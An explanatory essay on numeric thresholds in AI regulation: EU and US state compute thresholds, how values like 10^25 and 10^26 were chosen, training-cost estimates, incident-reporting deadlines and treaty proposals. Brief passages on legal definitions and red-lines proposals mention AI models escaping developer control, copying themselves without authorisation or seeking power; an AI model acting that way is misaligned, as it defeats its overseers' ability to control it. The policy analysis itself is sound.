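# Fixed thresholds in AI rules: how they are set, kept and revised

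## What a fixed threshold is and which ones govern AI

A fixed threshold is a set value of a measured quantity at which a rule starts, stops or changes what it requires. Examples include a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour and a voting age of 18. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written thresholds into rules for artificial intelligence, mostly for the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The quantity is usually the amount of computation used to make a model. Other thresholds in the same laws concern a developer's yearly revenue or the hours or days it has to report an accident.

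Any threshold has four parts: the quantity measured, the value, the consequence of crossing it, and the person or body with the power to change it. For a speed limit, these are the car's speed, 50 kilometres an hour, a fine, and the council or ministry that sets the limit. Two laws may use the same value but attach different duties to it. A value that an executive body can amend by itself will probably be revised differently over time from one that only a legislature can amend, even if the two are identical today. Lawyers call a threshold "bright-line" when anyone can tell which side a case falls on without using judgement.

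### Rules and standards

The main alternative to a number is a standard, which states an aim, such as "reasonable care", and leaves its application to judgement in each case. The best-known economic comparison of the two is "Rules versus Standards", a 1992 article by Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard. Kaplow distinguishes them by when the law's content is settled. A lawmaker writing a rule decides what is forbidden before anyone acts, for example driving above 55 miles an hour. If the law instead forbids driving at an "excessive speed", which is a standard, a judge or official decides much of what that means afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, because somebody has to study the matter in advance and pick the number. Standards take more work to apply, since drivers have to guess how a court will see their conduct and the court has to decide when the case arrives.

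Which of the two is cheaper overall depends on how many cases there are. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them to one case. Over n cases the rule is cheaper when

R + n × r < S + n × s, which is the same as n > (R − S) / (s − r).

If a rule costs $1 million more to prepare than a standard and saves $2,000 a case (both figures are invented), it pays for itself after 500 cases. Speed limits pass that test easily. A rule for training very large AI models may not, because few companies train them and each new model differs from the last, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard. But the size of s, the saving per case, favours a rule. A developer that cannot tell whether a law applies to its next model has to settle the question before it commits many millions of dollars to training, and a numerical threshold lets it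 do so at little cost.

Numeric limits also produce two kinds of error. A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to a case outside its purpose. For example, someone who drives at 60 on a straight, dry, empty road breaks the 50 limit but endangers nobody. The limit is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases its purpose covers, because a driver who passes a school at 48 in thick fog obeys it and may kill someone. Kaplow warned against treating such errors as an unavoidable result of having rules. A lawmaker can write a longer rule, with lower limits for fog and school hours, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Much of the error therefore comes from simplicity, and the thresholds in AI law are very simple rules.

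The California Legislature knowingly accepted some under-inclusion for the time being in *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on developers of the most advanced models. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

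A car's speed has a direct physical bearing on the harm the car can do. The computation behind an AI model has no such direct bearing, and lawmakers use it as a proxy, a quantity that people measure because they think it goes with the thing of real concern. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend it on those terms: as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, along with some mechanism for updating the number. (How legislators arrived at the particular values is a separate history.)

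In AI laws, "compute" means the amount of arithmetic that hardware performs, not the hardware itself. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car travels rather than its speed. A small cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a month, and the law treats the two training runs as equal. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

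Developers rarely need to count operations one by one. For the usual kind of language model a short formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that developers split the training text into. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

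Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows the formula at work. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The result is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's 10^26. The same model therefore falls into the strictest category under European law and outside the Californian law altogether. If Meta had kept the same number of parameters, it would have reached the European threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 41 trillion.

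The formula is an approximation, and some designs need an adjustment. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so the estimate should count only those. The formula also covers only the main training run. Developers usually then use more operations on fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it according to how well they score.

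### The legal thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, two compute thresholds apply to general-purpose models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set the lower one, 10^23 FLOP, in guidelines of July 2025 rather than in the Act itself. Reaching it indicates, but does not prove, that a model which can generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

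The higher number, 10^25 FLOP, is in Article 51 of the Act. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model, the category with the heaviest duties. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may place a model below the number in the category on other grounds. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the Commission names a model's autonomy and its use of tools as factors that can decide the classification. The EU has therefore combined a number with a standard, and the number mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case.

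The American thresholds are now in state law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a federal threshold, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, lists the EU's 10^25 threshold as in force and points out that neither the EU instrument nor the federal order attached any duty to the computation a model uses after training.

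California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the developers they cover operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

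The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use closely matching wording to define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Both include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. The formula above counts only the main run's tokens, so it gives a minimum for the legal total. The table gives the numbers as of autumn 2026.

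| Law | Quantity | Value | Consequence of crossing it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | Training compute of a model that generates text, speech, images or video | More than 10^23 FLOP | Indication that the model is general-purpose: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | The Commission, by issuing new guidelines |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, risk mitigation, cybersecurity, incident reports | The Commission, by delegated act |
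| California, SB 53 | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model, incident reports | The legislature; a state department recommends changes yearly from 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developer's gross revenue in the previous calendar year | More than $500 million | In addition: a published frontier safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | As above |
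| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | The legislature; a state office may recommend changes yearly from 2028 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developer's gross revenue in the previous calendar year | More than $500 million | As in California, with a disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs | As above |
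| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | The legislature; a state agency may recommend changes yearly from 2029 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Developer's gross revenue in the previous calendar year | More than $500 million | As in New York, with the framework and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | As above |

The revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A developer that meets both tests counts as a large developer and must publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties stated levels of capability to safeguards. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capability in that policy. In both New York and Illinois, only large developers face civil penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident, up to $1 million for a first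 violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above 10^26 operations must report incidents but faces no such penalty if it fails to.

New York originally defined a large developer by compute. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with a revenue test identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The state made this change before the law had taken effect.

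The European Commission may amend the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold itself, although most of the Act can change only through the full legislative procedure. It does so by delegated act, which changes specified parts of an EU law without a new law and which the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. No state agency has a comparable power under the American laws. New York's legislators authorised an office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules that implement the state's Act and to consider further reporting requirements, but they did not mention the thresholds. The office may recommend updates in its annual report. The Illinois General Assembly gave its emergency management agency the same advisory role, with the first report due by 1 January 2029.

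The laws also include numbers in their definitions. In New York and Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed kinds of event, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Nobody can measure these quantities in advance, so, unlike with the 10^26 threshold, a developer has to estimate them, and two careful developers could reach different estimates.

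### Time limits for reporting incidents

A deadline is also a threshold, measured in time. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Skadden, 2026) contrasts this with the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and developers then report to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police.

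The 72-hour period is exact, but deciding when it starts takes judgement. In Illinois it starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same wording but also lets the period start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates slowly may therefore dispute when its 72 hours began, though the wording about facts should limit how long it can delay the start by declining to reach a conclusion.

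European law began with a standard here. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", with no number. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 through which providers can show that they comply with the Act, supplies the numbers. Signatories undertake to send a first report within

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
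- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the file of its parameters);
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Different events start the reporting deadlines, so their lengths alone are not a fair comparison. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that has hurt nobody yet would call for a report within five days under the European code but might call for none in New York or Illinois, even though their 72-hour limit is shorter.

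### Three views of what to do with the numbers

All these values were set at a particular moment, and both AI models and training methods have changed since. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to plan for both new values and new metrics. Opinions on revision fall into three broad camps. The first holds that a threshold should stay where it is, because its worth lies in being hard to argue with, and each exception makes the next one easier. The second holds that governments should keep the threshold but revise its value on a schedule, either through a review clause, which requires someone to re-examine it by a stated date, or through indexation, which adjusts it by formula. The third holds that compute has become the wrong quantity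 to measure, and that lawmakers should replace it with another test, such as what a model can do or how large its developer is.

People who hold these views disagree partly about values, but four questions of fact do much to divide them:

- Does the number still pick out the right cases? If it does, there is little reason to replace it.
- Does one relaxation lead to more? The case for leaving a threshold alone leans heavily on the claim that it does.
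- Do governments revise thresholds in time? A schedule is worth little if the reviews come late or change nothing.
- What happens when the regulated party sets the number? Tests of capability raise this directly, since at present the developers themselves define most of them.

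## How the numbers in AI laws were chosen

Nobody has established how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Between 2023 and 2025, officials and legislators who needed a threshold mostly picked a power of ten close to the training compute of the largest models then in existence. Some copied a value from another government's rules, and some bargained over which companies the threshold would cover. Public documents record what they decided much better than why, particularly for the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds.

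### The American 10^26

The American threshold of 10^26 training operations appeared in congressional testimony six weeks before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The witness was Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, who had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) advised senators to require developers of powerful models to guard them against theft and submit them to independent safety assessments. He suggested applying these requirements to models above this threshold, and explained the value only by saying that it was "several times larger than any AI system made before".

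OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, probably the largest model in use at the time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of 10^26. In July 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors had similarly recommended a threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. A threshold set this way exempts existing products and applies to the next generation, about which regulators know least.

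In April 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had recommended to another Senate subcommittee that developers report training runs above 10^27 operations. Alstott described his testimony as building on Matheny's earlier appearances before Congress, but he did not explain why his own number was ten times lower.

Accounts differ on how much of the Order RAND wrote. In a 2024 letter, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, particularly for the section on reporting duties. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's letter is a partisan attack on the Order and does not establish who wrote the threshold, but the same value appears in both the testimony and the Order.

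The Order attached a different duty to the number than Alstott had proposed. Alstott wanted the government to be able to hold back unsafe models, whereas the Order required companies to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Also in September 2023, Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan of The Future Society, a think tank, proposed 10^26 as the level above which governments might prohibit development. A risk analysis would probably give different values for a reporting duty and a ban, since a ban needs much stronger grounds. No known public analysis supports 10^26 over 10^25 or 10^27 for any of these purposes. The Order's drafters treated the value as provisional and authorised the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly.

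The Order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. This value is not in Alstott's testimony, although he warned at length about engineered pandemics. His proposals on biology concerned companies that make synthetic DNA. He wanted them to screen any order above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs.

Pistillo and colleagues explain the lower number in such fields by noting that developers train specialised models with less compute than general ones. That explains why the biological threshold is lower, but not why it is a thousand times lower rather than a hundred. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI development, pointed out that the word "primarily" in the Order also left a gap. A general model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could take in every known protein sequence and still be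 covered by neither threshold, because most of its data would be something else.

### The European 10^25

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on the EU's threshold in the final negotiations on the AI Act in late 2023. Gulf News reported that the negotiators wanted to deal with powerful models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups. The threshold therefore had to be low enough to include GPT-4 and high enough to leave out small developers.

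Companies and governments fought over whether to have such a category. Google's *Non-paper AIA tiered approach* (2023), a lobbying paper from October, calls thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers "unsuitable". Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, instead drafted four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. In November, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules and backed a code of conduct. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the stricter tier for powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

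The compute threshold may also have changed during these weeks. Pistillo and colleagues, citing a press report of 20 November, think an earlier draft may have set it above 10^26. If so, the negotiators cut it at least tenfold in just over two weeks, and no public record of their reasons is known.

The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, gives a threshold of 10^25 without explaining it. Its definition of a floating-point operation matches the one in Biden's Order word for word. The Commission evidently took the definition from the Order but set a threshold ten times lower.

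The most likely explanation is that the two governments wanted to cover different models. The compromise text defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is very close to how the British government defined "frontier AI" at its AI Safety Summit a month before. A threshold meant to include the most advanced existing models has to be below them, whereas Alstott's was meant to be above them. If GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the nearest power of ten below it is 10^25 and the nearest above it is 10^26. The tenfold difference could therefore come from Brussels rounding GPT-4's figure down and Washington rounding it up, though no official text confirms this.

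The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, presents 10^25 as a way to capture the most advanced models and adds that training one costs tens of millions of euros. It contains no analysis of what harm a model at 10^25 could do that a model at 10^24 could not, or of whether regulators could safely wait until 10^26.

### What the two thresholds cost to reach

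The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 had a large effect on which companies the rules covered. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, put a price on each in March 2024. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, started from Nvidia's H100, then the company's newest AI chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. He assumed that a developer would achieve 40% of that speed and pay $2 for each hour of a chip's time:

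operations per chip-hour = 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 2.88 × 10^18

chip-hours for 10^26 operations = 10^26 / (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million

cost = 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million.

Clark added 50% for faults and restarts, which gave about $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25. The estimates cover only computation, not salaries or data, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Clark assumed that developers would use 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast on the H100 as the more usual 16-bit kind, so a 16-bit run would cost roughly twice as much. For Nvidia's older A100 chip, he estimated $119 million for 10^26 operations before any allowance for faults and nearly $180 million with it.

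Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that the French developer Mistral had spent more than $10 million on its Mistral Large model. He therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when drafting the law. If he was right about Mistral, the resistance of November 2023 had not kept Europe's own developers out of the strictest category. Two years later, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

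### California's cost and revenue tests

California's first bill on frontier models, SB 1047, copied the federal number. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and it used the same words as Biden's Order to cover models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Using the same number lets a developer that has counted its operations for one government reuse the total for another, but it also carries over the original choice without any new examination. The figure, which Alstott explained in half a sentence, now determines which developers three state laws cover.

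Before passing the bill, the legislature added a second condition, that the computation must cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model would itself be covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

At Clark's prices, the two conditions for new models were almost equivalent, since a run of 10^26 operations cost $104 million. If the price per operation had halved, that run would have cost $52 million and the bill would no longer have applied to it. A developer would have needed about 1.9 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The cost condition therefore acted as a form of indexation, raising the effective threshold whenever prices fell. This would have protected companies with modest budgets, but lower prices do not make a model trained with 10^26 operations any safer.

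Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Because these objections were to using size as the measure, a different threshold would not have answered them.

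The report that Newsom commissioned from Bommasani and colleagues followed in June 2025. They distinguish four things that a threshold can measure:

- the developer, for example by its number of employees;
- the cost of development, including training compute;
- the model's own properties, such as its results in tests of dangerous capability;
- its impact, such as the number of people who use it.

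Bommasani and colleagues mainly advise matching the measure to the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue, and one that worries about cyberattacks can look at how well models find flaws in software. The researchers also ask when a measure's value becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute has an advantage in timing because developers can estimate it before training begins, while test results come only afterwards and the number of users later still. Outside checks matter because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that a law does not apply to them. The researchers cite an earlier AI law in New York, where the regulated companies made that decision and widespread "null compliance" followed.

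The report concludes that lawmakers should not use compute alone. It also advises against general measures of company size, because small companies can build influential models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed, and a size test may catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The report explains how to choose what to measure but does not recommend a threshold value.

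Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which combines the two measures that drew the most caution in the report. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, but imposes much lighter duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to be able to shut a model down completely.

The revenue test applies only to companies that also meet the compute threshold, so it does not cover large companies that are merely experimenting with AI. The report's other objection, that a company with little revenue can build a powerful model, still applies. Analysis of what models can do would not help to choose between $50 million, $500 million and $5 billion, because revenue shows how easily a company can afford to comply but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

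### The Commission's 10^23

The reasoning behind the EU's lower threshold, which indicates that a model is general-purpose, is unusually well documented. An explanatory passage in the AI Act, called a recital, says that models with at least a billion parameters and "a large amount of data" should count as general. It does not specify how much data is large. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a working document from April of that year, converted the phrase into a compute value based on four models, which it does not name.

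| Model | Type | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^22? | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| B | Language | 1 billion | 3 × 10^21 | No | No |
| C | Language | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| D | Image | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

The Commission's AI Office used these values to propose a threshold of 10^22. The sample was small, and its highest value was 40 times its lowest. The AI Office called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. It considered benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, but judged them too immature. It also wanted a criterion that companies could check easily, since many would have to find out whether the law applied to them.

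The final guidelines of 18 July 2025 raised the threshold to 10^23, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows in a comparison of the two texts. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats the increase as a sign that the criteria will change with the technology. The explanation for the number stayed much the same, however, and a model with about one billion parameters and a substantial dataset would typically meet the new threshold too, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

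The formula for training compute shows how much that asks of a language model. To reach 10^23 operations with one billion parameters, a developer would need

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens.

That is more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 400 times larger. At 10^22, the figure would be 1.7 trillion tokens, less than the 3 trillion that Model A's developer used. Of the Commission's own four examples, only the image generator exceeds the final value. The same reasoning was used to justify two numbers ten times apart within three months, so it can have had little influence on the choice between them. In practice, the increase eased the burden on developers of small language models.

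The category concerns how many kinds of task a model can perform, so a risk analysis would not settle this number either. The relevant evidence would be a study of whether models become markedly more versatile at around 10^22, 10^23 or 10^24 operations. The working document says the Commission's Joint Research Centre was supplying scientific evidence, but the document's own calculation is based on the four models.

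### Powers of ten and evidence of risk

Nearly everyone who proposed a compute threshold in this period chose a power of ten. In October 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a moratorium on training above 10^24, and Matheny's reporting threshold of 10^27 was a thousand times higher. SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned models is a rare exception.

A good argument for round numbers is that a threshold such as 4 × 10^25 would imply a precision that nobody has. Developers can improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it tools or better instructions, and Pistillo and colleagues cite research that puts the gain from such methods at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more training compute. The choice of which power of ten to use still needs its own reason, because moving from one to the next changed the cost of reaching the threshold from about $10 million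 to $104 million and decided whether GPT-4 fell under the rules. The reasons on record mostly concern which models and companies the rules should cover.

Pistillo and colleagues make one argument based on risk. They consider thresholds around 10^23 too low for general-purpose models, because the smaller models that such a threshold would add had not posed extreme risks. This experience counts against setting the strictest duties at 10^23, but it gives no basis for choosing between 10^25 and 10^26, since hardly anyone had experience with models in that range when the two governments chose their values.

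They also suggest starting oversight below the level of real concern, as a safety margin for later improvements. Suppose a regulator is worried about capabilities that normally take 10^26 operations to reach. Dividing that figure by 30 or by 5 gives a starting point between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The European threshold is within that range, but the calculation works only if there is already evidence that 10^26 is the level to worry about.

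## The case for keeping a threshold fixed

The thin evidence behind 10^25 and 10^26 weakens the case for them as measures of danger, but it matters less to people who value a threshold because it stays fixed. Their best-developed arguments come from embryo research, where many countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, attributes the rule's success to its clarity, stability and public trust, and advises caution about any change.

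In AI, the nearest equivalent is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories also include Scott Wiener, who introduced California's SB 1047, and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. They ask governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that would hold "under any circumstances". The organisers' examples include giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches and developing systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. The call gives no compute value and endorses no particular prohibition.

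Several draft treaties would ban training above a stated compute value, but their drafters mostly expect to revise the number. The full case for a fixed threshold therefore has to combine arguments from bioethics, the AI proposals and some older work in economics and law.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than 11.40, but people chose it because they expected the other person to choose it and knew that person was reasoning the same way. Schelling called such solutions focal points.

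He later used the idea to explain limits in war. The main armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Both sides can recognise a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas a rule that allowed some gas would start arguments about how much, where and against whom.

A conspicuous but arbitrary line may hold when a carefully reasoned one does not, because there is no calculation behind it to dispute. Suppose a government calculates from a model of risk that training should stop at 3.7 × 10^25 operations. A rival government can change one assumption and get 6 × 10^25, and each new study gives somebody a reason to reopen the question. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* points out that countries that permit embryo research have mostly settled on 14 days without a treaty.

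In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that numerical limits on AI prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Their own draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to developing more capable models.

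### Compute values in treaty proposals

Schelling also argued that a party making a limited concession needs an obvious place to stop, or its opponent will expect it to keep retreating. If training compute has such a place, people who want to ban the largest training runs should have found it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals: Scher and colleagues' treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a worldwide "pause button" for AI training; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and others; and *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds a treaty that Bilge drafted separately. The last column of the table uses Jack Clark's prices from March 2024.

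| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Lower tier | Cost of reaching the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 | $1 million |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | None listed | $10 million |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 2.5 × 10^25 | Above 10^23, only in a joint international laboratory | $26 million |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Licence above 10^25 | $1 billion |
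| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Licence above 10^25 | $1 billion |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would break the first three limits but not the last two. Bilge and Miotti, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, have also supported much lower limits elsewhere. Bilge's own treaty sets its ban at a fortieth of the paper's level, and the moratorium that Miotti co-proposed in 2023 started at 10^24 operations.

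These authors have similar fears and use the same unit, so their disagreement is strong evidence that there is no obvious place to stop. Choosing powers of ten narrows the candidates but still leaves several. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They set the limit for their ban slightly below the training compute of leading models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, to leave a margin for better training methods. By their count, 50 to 100 models were already above that limit in mid-2025.

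The treaty would not keep the number fixed either. The head of its technical body could change the number immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto on that council.

A biological marker supported the 14-day limit on embryo research. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, appears at about that time. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines used to prohibit research beyond 14 days or the appearance of the streak, whichever came first. No comparable change is known to occur in an AI model when its training reaches 10^25 operations.

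The prohibitions that the red-lines campaign discusses are closer to "no gas", because handing a nuclear launch decision to a machine differs in kind from leaving it with a person. But it can be much harder to test whether a system breaks them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by supporters of the campaign, gives the example of a ban on AI systems that seek power. It is unclear whether a system would break this ban by asking for more computing time to finish a harmless task. The authors propose defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This requires the kind of judgement that a bright-line threshold is meant to avoid.

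A value can also become a focal point after it is adopted, just as Grand Central is an obvious meeting place partly because people already meet there. The EU's 10^25 and the American states' 10^26 now have this advantage over numbers that exist only in proposals, and both of the proposals with a ban at 10^27 would start licensing at the EU's value. Coordination is therefore a better argument for keeping an adopted threshold than for choosing a particular one. The argument is weaker while two adopted values are in use, and neither is yet the threshold for a ban.

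### Limits set in advance

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors onto the rocks. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The argument for fixing a threshold early has the same steps:

1. Before anyone can cross the line, few people stand to gain from crossing it, so they can judge the matter fairly.
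2. They can foresee that scientists or companies will one day have careers or money at stake.
3. Those interests will influence what people then believe about the risks.
4. The earlier judgement should therefore bind the later one, and changing it should be difficult.

In 2016, the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, applied this reasoning to embryo research in *On the 14-Day Rule and Other Limits*. Two laboratories had recently come close to the 14-day limit for the first time. The Center pointed out that people had agreed on many limits in biology before anyone could break them. When three bioethics scholars proposed revisiting the rule in the same month as the laboratories' results, the Center asked "why now?" and suggested that the rule had simply become inconvenient. It compared the rule to speed limits, which lawmakers do not base on how fast cars can go, even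 though production cars have been able to exceed 150 miles an hour since 1959.

The American threshold for AI, Jeff Alstott's 10^26, partly fits this pattern, since it did not require any company to give up a product. Scher and colleagues add a reason for acting early that is specific to AI. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

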